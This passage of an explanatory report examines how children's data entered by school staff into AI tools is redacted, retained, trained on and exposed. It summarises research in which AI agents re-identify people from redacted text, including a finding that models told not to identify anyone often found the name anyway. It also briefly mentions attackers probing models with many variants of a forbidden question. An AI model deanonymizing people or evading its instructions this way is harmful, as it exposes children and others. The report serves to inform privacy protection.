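The most important example is probably the platform's essay-grading assistant. Teachers typically sent it ten messages in a conversation, because they submitted at least one for each pupil's work. The pupils' writing therefore went into an AI system that they were not using themselves. A nine-year-old's essay on "a time I was scared" may reveal as much about her as anything she would tell a chatbot. SchoolAI passed such requests on to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. New York's rules forbid staff from grading with AI, but the model policy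 for Washington, DC, allows it with safeguards.

None of these studies allows a comparison of what children enter about themselves with what staff enter about them. The first premise may well be true of typed text in a district where every child has an account, but it is much less plausible once files, essays and connected mailboxes are included.

### Unapproved use

Unapproved use means that staff enter data into an AI tool or a personal account that their employer has not cleared for that data. Employers see little of it, and estimates of how common it is are poor.

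The most reliable figure comes from the department in Victoria, which searched its own logs instead of asking staff. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website on a work device between July and December 2023. The count includes people who visited only once and leaves out use on phones or home computers. The department then emailed the nearly 900 employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use. According to OVIC, ten replied, describing uses such as translation, essay writing and a small program for Outlook. Anyone who had pasted in a case note would have had reason not to reply.

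Surveys can produce more dramatic numbers from much weaker evidence. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reported that 55% of Dutch municipal employees use AI at work without formal guidelines. According to Uniserver's *Half of municipal employees use AI on their own initiative*, the survey questioned 1,023 people who make decisions about IT, of whom 78 worked in government. It did not question ordinary caseworkers about their own use. Uniserver commissioned the survey and promotes private AI systems as the solution. The figure could be roughly right, but it is closer to an estimate by managers than to a measurement.

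Official breach reports have a different weakness, since employers can report only the breaches they discover. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* says the Dutch data protection authority has warned of a rise in reports about workplace chatbots. Computable adds that staff often use the chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules. *Datalekkenrapportage 2025*, published by the authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), records 39,407 breach reports of all kinds in 2025, of which only 2,428 involved a cyberattack. That low share is consistent with breaches by well-meaning employees working to deadlines, but the figures do not show how many of those employees were using AI.

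Several conditions make unapproved use likely in schools. Teachers can sign up for the main chatbots with a personal email address, and even some education platforms don't ask for proof that the school agrees. Chalkbeat reported that 58% of the 1,135 American educators surveyed by Education Week in autumn 2024 had received no training on AI, though that share has probably fallen since. People on personal accounts also tend to keep the default settings. In a survey of 211 regular chatbot users in Britain, reported in *Hoovered up as a data point* by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, only 7% had opted out of letting companies train models on their conversations. The respondents were members of the public, and teachers might be more careful with pupils' data than with their own.

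An employer can block tools as well as forbid them. OVIC ordered the Victorian department to stop child protection staff from reaching 15 named services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and the writing aid Grammarly, and to keep looking for new ones until 5 November 2026. The order did not cover AI features inside ordinary search engines. Blocking also does not stop staff from using private phones, just as Los Angeles's filter does not stop pupils from using theirs. Eindhoven's approach of offering one approved tool may work better, since a teacher who has a decent assistant at school has less reason to use her own. Reducing unapproved use is the best argument for giving staff access at all, but it does not require keeping pupils out.

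### Do staff enter more when children are shut out?

Nobody appears to have measured whether barring children from an AI tool changes how much information staff enter about them. It could increase or reduce the amount.

Limiting an AI tool to staff could increase the data it receives about children if adults take over tasks that the children did with the tool themselves. Suppose a class used to practise reading comprehension with a chatbot that commented on each answer. After pupils are banned from using it, the teacher has 28 sets of answers on paper, but she still has her own AI assistant. She may photograph the answers and ask it for comments. The AI system then receives the same answers as before, now perhaps with pupils' full names and the teacher's remarks about who needs extra help.

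Banning pupils from using chatbots could reduce the amount of data about them that staff enter, if much of that data comes from pupils' own use. Teachers who no longer receive chatbot transcripts from pupils cannot paste them into another tool. A well-publicised ban might also make staff more cautious, especially if parents start asking questions.

New York and Los Angeles could measure whether closing AI tools to children changes how much pupil data staff enter into theirs. They would need to count the prompts and files in their approved staff tools that mention a pupil, and compare this autumn's count with last autumn's. They would then need to compare the change with that in districts that have not closed their tools to children, because teachers' use of AI may be growing everywhere. They would have to do the counting before anyone removes names, which is why data like SchoolAI's cannot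 answer the question. The count would still miss what staff enter through personal accounts.

Until someone does this, it would be a mistake to credit the bans with reducing what adults enter or to blame them for increasing it. Whether the ban keeps the ten-year-old's story out of AI systems may depend on whether her teacher reads it himself or scans it into his AI assistant. If he scans it, it ends up where it would have gone if she had typed it in.

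## Whether removing names solves the problem

A teacher can remove the names from a behaviour note before pasting it, as the principals in Moore Public Schools had to. This is the simplest kind of de-identification, which means removing or altering details so that a record no longer identifies a particular person. Whether it is enough depends on what else the note contains and who reads it.

A direct identifier, such as a name or an email address, identifies a person on its own. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other details. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives gender, age, location and school name as examples. Pseudonymized text replaces direct identifiers with stand-ins, such as "Pupil 7", and anyone who holds the list matching stand-ins to people can reverse the change. Text is anonymous only when nobody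 can work out whom it describes, although legal definitions vary.

Suppose the teacher's note also includes some background, to explain why the girl has been unsettled.

| Version | Wording | Who could still identify her |
|---|---|---|
| With direct identifiers | Ana Reyes, fifth grade, threw Leo Marsh's lunch on the floor. She takes medicine at noon and her parents have just separated. | Anyone who reads it |
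| Pseudonymized | Pupil 7, fifth grade, threw Pupil 12's lunch on the floor. She takes medicine at noon and her parents have just separated. | Anyone with the list, and anyone who recognises the details |
| Close to anonymous | A pupil threw another pupil's lunch on the floor. | People who saw it happen |

A teacher who deletes only the names ends up with something like the pseudonymized version, which still contains the grade, the word "she", the medicine and the separation.

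### How many pupils fit the description

Suppose the school has 500 pupils in seven year groups, one pupil in 50 takes medicine at school, and one in 10 has parents who separated in the past year. I​f the two traits are unrelated, the numbers shrink quickly:

- pupils in her year group: 500 ÷ 7 ≈ 71
- those who also take medicine at school: 71 × 1/50 ≈ 1.4
- those whose parents also separated recently: 1.4 × 1/10 ≈ 0.14

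The last figure is the average number of pupils in a year group who would have both traits. The note already shows that one pupil has them. Each of the other 70 has a 1 in 500 chance of having both, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/500)⁷⁰, or about 87%. A lunch supervisor who knows both facts about the girl has therefore probably identified her. The word "she" rules out about half the year group, which raises that chance to about 93%.

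The calculation assumes that the traits are unrelated, but they may not be. If the medicine is for anxiety, children whose parents are separating may be more likely to take it. If half the children on medicine had separated parents, the chance that she is the only match would fall to about 50%.

However, the provider usually knows which teacher's account a prompt came from, and the teacher cannot remove that information by editing the prompt. An account in a teacher's name can narrow the search to a single class. In a class of 28, knowing the medicine would then be enough to identify the girl about 58% of the time.

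A stranger who reads the nameless note can see that it probably describes just one child, but doesn't know who takes medicine at that school. To get a name, the stranger needs a second source that contains both the traits and the names. That source doesn't need to contain much. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's well-known finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. News stories can also be enough. Washington State once released hospital records that listed the hospital, the diagnosis and the doctor, but no names or addresses. Researchers matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026). For the girl, the second source might be a stolen class register or her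 mother's public posts about the separation.

### What language models add

Language models can fill in details that a writer left out, because they have learned which details tend to occur together. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage. Even without a name, a birth date or an address, a reader can guess that she is an adult woman from a wealthy neighbourhood. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general-purpose models could infer personal attributes from text at a scale nobody had managed before, and that the usual ways of anonymizing it did not prevent this.

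Jiang and colleagues ran standard redaction software over 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, then trained a small model to guess what was missing. It recovered the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time. In predicting the patient's borough, it scored 78 on redacted notes and 83 on unredacted notes, on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect ranking, so redaction had hidden little about where patients lived.

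Finding the individual patient was much harder. Jiang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a complete list of patients, and it picked the right one at most 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as the best simple guess. The model was much smaller than current ones, which might do better.

Schoolwork can also reveal things about pupils when their names are removed. The Learning Agency's *Improving Student Writing Through AI* describes a 2024 study of essay scoring at the Educational Testing Service, in which Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang noted that ChatGPT might be inferring pupils' race or ethnicity from their essays.

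Lermen and colleagues used models to identify people from their writing. A model extracts identifying clues from the text, searches for people who fit, compares the best candidates, and estimates its confidence so that it can decline to answer when unsure. In one test, the researchers selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their AI agent, which could search the web, correctly named 226 of them. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers note that people who had linked to their LinkedIn pages were probably easier to find than most.

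Anthropic accidentally created a more realistic test when it published redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li tried to identify 24 of the scientists interviewed and apparently succeeded with six. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33. Neither result is certain, because only the scientists could confirm the matches.

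In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. They selected 143 that at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified, and masked the remaining names, places and similar details with Microsoft's redaction tool, Presidio. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The 85% figure cannot be generalised to all people, because every interview in the sample was identifiable to begin with. Still, the results show that masking helps little when the clues are ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a number of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34%.

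Wen and Li also tried instructing the models not to identify anyone. The average fell to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it while searching. Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but a model gave a wrong answer, it usually named a specific individual, so a wrong guess about the girl's note could attribute it to another child.

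A ten-year-old is much harder to find this way than a scientist. Wen and Li tested only people who had published details about themselves online, and they warn against applying their rates to everyone. The girl may appear online in a swimming result and a line in a newsletter, neither of which mentions her medicine. A web search might still identify her through her parents, if they post about the separation or work somewhere the note mentions. For most pupils, though, the person most likely to recognise them from a nameless note is probably someone who already knows them.

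Models can also identify people by how they write. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her as the author of unpublished writing she gave it, including a draft progress report on a pupil. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens describes similar results for a much less famous blogger. Claude could not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes guessed people they knew.

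Most teachers have not published enough to be identified by comparing a note with their other writing, and the provider already knows whose account a prompt came from. The comparison could matter after a leak, if an outsider got the text without the account. The outsider could then identify a teacher with a long-running blog from a nameless note, which would lead to her class.

### How well redaction software works

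Staff who are too busy to remove identifying details by hand can use software. Judging the software requires knowing both what share of the identifiers it finds and what share of its removals are identifiers, because a tool that deleted every word would find every name but leave nothing to read.

Zhou and colleagues examined 1,000 maths tutoring sessions that a platform had already redacted with Presidio. They found 159 names that it had missed, many of them for reasons likely to come up in children's typing, such as a missing capital letter. Presidio would recognise "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia". In 65% of the messages it altered, it had also removed something it should have left alone, such as the end of a long decimal that it mistook for a driving licence number. The researchers did not have the original text, so they relied on an AI model, with human checks, to find the errors.

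*Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another study of pupils' tutoring sessions, compared Presidio with a commercial model and with the researchers' own two-step system. In that system, small models flag anything that might be an identifier, and a larger model decides from the context whether to remove it. For example, the larger model has to distinguish a pupil called Riemann from the mathematician in a lesson on Riemann sums.

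| Tool | Identifiers found in short chats | Correct removals in short chats | Identifiers found in long lessons | Correct removals in long lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 82% | 15% | 91% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 96% | 39% | 98% |
| Two-step system | 98% | 93% | 98% | 95% |

A good chatbot asked to list the identifiers in a long transcript therefore missed most of them. The two-step system did far better, but its developers had trained it on sessions from the same two platforms, and such training doesn't always transfer. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one model trained on a standard set of hospital notes found only 39% of the names in a different set, while older tools that look names up in dictionaries found 97%.

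Palacios and colleagues tested redaction on notes about children with cancer at a Texas hospital. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of the identifiers. An established tool from Stanford found 76%, though without the list of patients' details that it normally works from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still left 211 identifiers in 97 notes, about two per note. Of these, 61 were local, such as building names and "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When the researchers told the model to look for details of this kind, it missed 13. Together, the language models also removed 414 identifiers that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and agreed that all were identifiers.

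A school has its own shorthand, such as the nickname of the room where upset children go or "the Tuesday group" for a therapy session. A teacher who has used these words for years may not notice that they identify anyone.

Where the redaction software runs also matters, because a model on a company's servers receives the names before it removes them. The hospital researchers had a contract under which the service kept nothing. A school that wants names removed before any text leaves the building needs a tool that runs on site, and the two-step tutoring system can run on a single powerful laptop.

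Some education companies tell schools that they remove names themselves. Chalkbeat reported that Khanmigo, Khan Academy's assistant, and MagicSchool, a platform for teachers, both warn staff against entering pupils' details and try to detect and delete any that get in. Khan Academy's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, said the company anonymizes everything it sends to its model. If that works perfectly, the company behind the model gets no names, but Khan Academy still receives them. MagicSchool tells teachers that it strives to "promptly remove any accidentally submitted information", so it does not guarantee removal, and any removal happens after the information has arrived. Neither statement gives the number of names that get through, and the tests above suggest that it is unlikely to be zero.

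### When taking out the names still helps

Imperfect de-identification can still prevent a lot of harm. If thieves publish a million prompts, classmates who search for the girl's name will find nothing if her teacher removed it from the note. Neither will an employee of the provider who looks up a neighbour's daughter. An employee who reads the note by chance will learn that a fifth-grader has had a bad month, but not which one. Most people who might see a leaked note are strangers, and most of them would not spend even $4 to identify the child.

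Heavier rewriting protects people better than masking. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests both methods on 53 of the published Anthropic interviews in which an AI agent had identified the speaker. After Presidio masked the interviews, three models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the speakers. After a purpose-built system found and rewrote the revealing details, they could identify no more than seven. However, the rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher would want, compared with 96% after Presidio. A stricter method, which replaced words at random, protected everyone but kept none of the information.

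These benefits depend on the teacher removing the details before the text reaches the provider, and on the reader not knowing the school. Always calling the girl "Pupil 7" also weakens the protection over time, because a reader can link the notes. By June the notes might mention her medicine, her parents, her reading group and a broken arm, and each trait that only one pupil in 10 shares rules out about nine-tenths of the remaining children.

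The best approach for the behaviour note is to leave out everything the assistant doesn't need. It can write a kind letter about a thrown lunch just as well without the girl's name, grade, medicine or family situation, and the teacher can add the name afterwards. But staff also use AI for work that depends on such details. In Washington, DC, OSSE's model policy lets staff use it to draft language for special-education plans, and a useful plan might draw on a child's diagnosis, reading level and weekly hours of therapy. Most adults at her school could recognise the child from those details, even without her name.

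## What AI providers keep and what they train on

If the teacher leaves enough detail in the behaviour note to identify the girl, her privacy depends on what the provider does with it. The provider can store the note, let a person read it, train a model on it, or pass it to another company. The third premise of the argument for staff-only tools was only that the provider soon deletes whatever gets in and does not train on it.

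A provider's promise about training on data does not cover how long it keeps that data, and vice versa. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats in ChatGPT, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A provider could keep a no-training promise and still store the data for years.

### Personal accounts

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, examines 28 policies, help pages and notices from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them dated from May 2025. After Anthropic changed its terms that autumn, all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The finding is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. The study also covers only what the companies told users, which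 may differ from what they did.

OpenAI still trains on chats from Free, Plus and Pro accounts by default, and opting out protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. A teacher who has opted out may well give the gentler letter a thumbs up, but any thumbs up or thumbs down lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

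Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in. Anthropic (2025) then told existing users that to keep using Claude they had to choose by 8 October 2025 whether to allow training, and extended retention to five years for anyone who allowed it. Anthropic keeps the training copies in de-identified form, according to its *How long do you store my data?* Users who later opt out can keep their chats out of future training, but not out of models that Anthropic has already trained or is currently training.

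King and colleagues describe Google's and Microsoft's consumer terms of May 2025. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36, and it could train on them. Microsoft trained on Copilot chats unless the user opted out, but it did not train on the contents of uploaded files. It was the only one of the six providers to state that it removed names, addresses and similar details from chats before training. That would help the girl, though her medicine and her parents' separation might still be in the text.

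Some developers limit training on children's chats. Microsoft did not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. These protections depend on the age of the account holder. The girl's teacher is an adult, so a company could train on the behaviour note without breaking its own policy. Under Microsoft's policy, the same story would have been excluded from training if a thirteen-year-old had typed it into her own Copilot account.

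Chatbots also keep notes about their users. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saved memories, which a user asks the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the chatbot infers from past chats. If a teacher writes about her class all term, her chatbot might store the fact that one pupil's parents are separating. She has to manage this extra copy through separate settings. King and colleagues report that ChatGPT may use memories when it sends queries to outside search companies, so the fact could also reach those companies.

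### School, business and developer accounts

Organisations get better privacy terms than consumers. OpenAI (2026) does not train by default on content from its business and education products or from its developer platform, which other companies use to build apps on its models. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying organisations have privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it, if they can get it at all.

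The terms on deletion are much less protective. Business chats in ChatGPT stay in the user's account until she deletes them, according to OpenAI's training site. The owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit of 90 days or more, though OpenAI warns that short limits make the product less useful. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers set a limit of 30 days or more. So the provider of a school account probably won't train on the note, but it will delete the note soon only if someone at the school sets a limit or deletes the chat.

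The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's main terms in late 2026.

| Account | Trains by default? | How long it keeps ordinary chats | What it may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | De-identified chats; anything needed for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Training copies and rated chats, 5 years; flagged chats, 2 years |
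| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Until the user or the organisation's limit removes them, then up to 30 days | Anything the law requires |
| Claude, school district | No | Until the user or the district's limit removes them | Rated chats, 5 years; flagged chats, 2 years |
| OpenAI, developer access | No | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Files and stored conversations, until the developer deletes them |
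| Anthropic, developer access | No | Up to 30 days | Files, until the developer deletes them; flagged requests, 2 years |

A "flagged" chat is one the provider's software has marked as a possible breach of its rules. The software also scores these chats, and Anthropic may keep the scores for up to seven years, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*

The developer terms govern the model company's copy of whatever teachers type into a platform such as SchoolAI, so schools often depend on these terms without knowing it. An office assistant that searches school records may also store an index of those records with the model company. With some of OpenAI's features, that index stays until the developer deletes it.

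The terms also depend on where the app's maker rents its model. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer, explains that Microsoft kept prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse and that OpenAI could not see them. Likewise, customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's managed version have to check the cloud company's terms instead of Anthropic's.

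### Tools offered only to teachers

Anthropic and OpenAI each give American teachers a free product that pupils may not use. Under the *Claude for Teachers* terms, Anthropic does not train on conversations, sell pupils' data, use it for advertising or build profiles of pupils. It gives schools 15 days to object before it adds a new subprocessor, and lets districts audit its controls once a year. If a district leaves, Anthropic deletes its copies of the data within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. It forwards parents' requests about a child's information to the teacher or the district.

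These are good terms, but Anthropic leaves it to the school or district to decide whether staff may enter the behaviour note. Although the tool is only for staff, Anthropic tells teachers who signed up on their own without authorisation not to include identifiable information about pupils. Education Week reported that Anthropic clarified in August 2026 that teachers who upload pupils' work without district approval might still break the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main federal law on school records.

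Under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), a teacher who signs up guarantees that her school has authorised her to accept the terms on its behalf. It is not known how many teachers ask their principal first. The data about pupils then belongs to the school, and OpenAI may use it only to run the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may not use this data to improve its products, but it may use teachers' feedback without restriction.

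Both products can also let other people in the school read the note. A district can take over a teacher's ChatGPT account and read its contents, and the owner of a district's Claude organisation can read or delete any member's chats. Administrators could use this access to delete old notes about pupils, or to read the blunt first version that the girl's parents never saw.

### When each copy of the note should be gone

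Suppose the teacher pastes the note on 1 December 2026, then either forgets about the chat or deletes it on 18 December. Suppose also that the personal accounts have training switched on, and that the district has set Claude's shortest limit, 30 days, which runs from the day she pastes the note. The table shows when each possible copy should disappear if the provider keeps to its terms.

| Copy | Personal ChatGPT account | Personal Claude account | District's Claude account |
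|---|---|---|---|
| The chat, if she forgets it | No end date | No end date | 31 December 2026, or a few days later |
| The chat, if she deletes it on 18 December | 17 January 2027 | 17 January 2027 | 17 January 2027 at the latest |
| A copy for training | No stated end date | Up to 1 December 2031 | None |
| A copy that the provider's software flagged | No stated end date | Up to 1 December 2028 | Up to 1 December 2028 |
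| A copy attached to a rating she gave that day | No stated end date | 1 December 2031 | 1 December 2031 |

The girl will be fifteen in December 2031. Most of the long retention periods depend on something unusual, such as a flag or a rating, and the training copy should not carry the teacher's name. But if the note survives, by far the most likely reason is that the teacher never deleted the chat.

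The school account does better mainly because an administrator limited how long chats are kept. With OpenAI's 90-day minimum for Enterprise, the chat would expire on 1 March 2027, but without a limit it would stay until the teacher deleted it. Retention also depends on which app the teacher uses within an account. Claude for Teachers includes Cowork, an assistant that works on files on the teacher's computer. If an organisation has set no limit, Anthropic stores transcripts of Cowork sessions for six years, according to its *API and data retention*.

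A teacher can also delete a chat and leave its attachment behind. If the note was in a document that ChatGPT saved to her Library, she has to delete the document separately, and OpenAI's backups may then keep it for up to 30 more days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

### When a court overrides the deletion date

Almost every retention promise has an exception for legal obligations, and that exception can be wide. On 13 May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, until further order of the court. She then refused OpenAI's request to reconsider (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

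The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most developer access, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts or developers with zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Suppose a teacher had used her personal account in late May 2025 to soften a behaviour note, and had deleted the chat that evening. She could reasonably have expected OpenAI to erase it by the end of June, but OpenAI had to keep it, and neither she nor the pupil's family could prevent this.

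The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records the parties' agreement that OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September 2025, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

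The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over logs, starting with a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, rejecting the argument that it would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

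The newspapers want to know whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles, not what a staff member wrote about a lunchtime quarrel, and anyone is very unlikely to read one particular note among 108 million logs. Still, the logs come from accounts like those that Victorian child protection staff were using in 2023, so some could well concern people who have never used ChatGPT. The school contract made a difference here, because neither the preservation order nor the sample of 20 million logs covered Edu accounts.

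### People who may read the note

OpenAI allows authorised employees and contractors to read consumer chats to investigate abuse, help a user who asks for support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs every access. It also sends portions of users' content to outside companies that label data for it, and tells users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

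Google gave users a similar warning in 2025. When human reviewers had seen a chat, Google disconnected it from the user's account and kept it for three years, twice its default period. Disconnecting a chat from the teacher's account does not remove the details about the girl. King and colleagues also cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors routinely saw details that identified people, and the reporters identified at least one person themselves.

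Flagged chats are more likely to be read by a person. The behaviour note would probably not be flagged, but a counsellor's notes on suspected abuse might be, because software that looks for sexual or violent content involving children could mistake a report of abuse for such content. A provider may therefore keep a school's most sensitive records the longest.

### What trackers send to outside companies

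Websites often include trackers, pieces of other companies' code that measure visits or help target advertising. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish research institute, looked for trackers on the websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. They published preliminary findings in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) and the technical details in a report called LeakyLM.

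When a free user was logged in to ChatGPT, the site sent the title and web address of each conversation to Google Analytics, even if the user had rejected cookies. The titles describe the topic of the chat, so one such as "Letter about Ana's lunch incident" would reveal both the name and the subject. Claude's site sent the user's email address and the conversation's web address to Intercom, which runs its customer support window. If the user accepted optional cookies, Anthropic's settings also provided for forwarding data, including the email address, to eleven advertising and analytics services.

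A conversation's web address is harmless if only the conversation's owner can open it, which was the default for ChatGPT and Claude. Grok's conversations were open by default to anyone with the link. The researchers had no evidence that any tracker company had read a conversation. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers, which is consistent with these findings because a title sent to an analytics service is not the conversation itself.

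Jazlan and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the data the browser sent. Seventeen chatbots shared information with at least one outside company, and three sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft's session-recording service. They saw ChatGPT send only an identifier for the chat, whereas the IMDEA team saw it send the chat's title, perhaps because the two teams tested different accounts at different times. Gemini contacted no outside company, mainly because Google owns the trackers it uses. Private modes cut the tracking substantially.

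Both teams tested public websites, so their results apply more to the teacher's personal account than to a school contract. The trackers also affect the teacher more than the girl, because they mostly collect information about the person at the keyboard, which includes the girl only if the title mentions her.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider processes the prompt and returns a reply without storing either. OpenAI does this for approved developers by leaving their content out of its abuse logs and overriding any instruction to save a response. The New York Times case is good evidence that the arrangement is worth having, because the order to preserve data did not affect prompts that OpenAI had never stored.

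Teachers who use an ordinary chatbot cannot get zero retention, however, because saving chats is part of the product. Anthropic, for example, does not offer it for the chat windows of its Team and Enterprise plans. A school is more likely to get it indirectly, through an education company that has such an arrangement with its model provider. The provider then keeps no copy, but the education company may still save every conversation so that teachers can return to it. A school that hears "zero retention" from a salesperson should ask which companies it applies to.

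Developers can also lose zero retention for some data without meaning to, because Anthropic lets them turn on features that need to store it, such as file uploads. Outside tools connected to the model have their own rules for handling data. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

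In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models. It now lists these models in *Covered Models* and keeps their prompts and replies for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic keeps this text because some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text by default, and the company logs every case in which a reviewer does.

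OpenAI is trying to detect such patterns without holding the text. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks on content that stays on the customer's own systems. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. Anthropic has announced a similar option, to be phased in from autumn 2026, and lets some customers use zero retention in the meantime. A school assistant that writes letters home does not need the most capable model, so a developer could avoid the problem by using an older one.

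### Models on the school's own servers

A school could also avoid using an AI provider. King and colleagues point out that anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, on their own machines without giving data to another company. The behaviour note would then stay on the school's machines, and no outside firm could train on it, keep it for five years or receive a court order to preserve it.

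A school that runs the model locally has to decide, in the provider's place, whether the software logs prompts, which staff can read the logs and when the backups expire. Otherwise the software's default settings apply, and the note may stay on a server in the school office for longer than OpenAI would have kept it. A court can order a school to preserve records too. Running the model locally also doesn't limit what staff can look up through it.

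A hospital or a large district may have the staff to run all this well. A primary school would probably pay a company to run the server, so it would have a provider again. King and colleagues mention a possible compromise, a company called Tinfoil that runs models inside secure hardware enclaves. These are sealed areas of a computer that are meant to let customers verify that their data stays private, so a school would not have to rely only on the provider's word.

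## Whether a model memorizes what staff enter and can be made to reveal it

The fourth premise of the argument for staff-only tools was that a model trained on children's data would not reveal it. This premise matters only if someone trains a model on the behaviour note. The teacher's provider might do so, depending on her account and settings. A district or an education company might also train its own model on school records to write like the district's staff.

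### Memorization, extraction and two kinds of inference

Memorization is a model's storing of specific training text in its parameters. Nobody can open the parameters and read the text there, so researchers look for its effect on the model's predictions. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out one definition, counterfactual memorization, which compares models that differ in whether they trained on a text *x*:

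mem(*x*) = average score on *x* of models trained with *x* − average score on *x* of models trained without it

The score measures how well a model predicts the text of a note. If models that never saw the note predict it just as well as models trained on it, the training leaked no information about it.

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorized. Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. Attribute inference means using a model to deduce a fact about a person from other details. Mireshghallah and Li treat attribute inference separately because the model infers the fact rather than recalling it, so it needs no training text about the person.

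| Term | What it would look like for the behaviour note | Possible if nobody trained on the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | The model finds the note's exact wording far more probable than similar notes it never saw | No |
| Extraction | Someone types the note's opening words and gets back the part about the girl's medicine | No |
| Membership inference | Someone who has a copy of the note tests whether the company trained on it | No |
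| Attribute inference | Someone mentions that a ten-year-old visits the school nurse at noon every day, and the model suggests that she takes medicine | Yes |

Membership inference can do harm even though the attacker already has the text. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that belonging to a training set can itself be the secret, as with a model trained on patients who have a particular disease. If a company trained a model only on the files of pupils referred for counselling, anyone who showed that the girl's file was among them would learn that she had been referred. Her parents might also use the technique to check whether a provider had kept a promise not to train.

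### How researchers test for extraction

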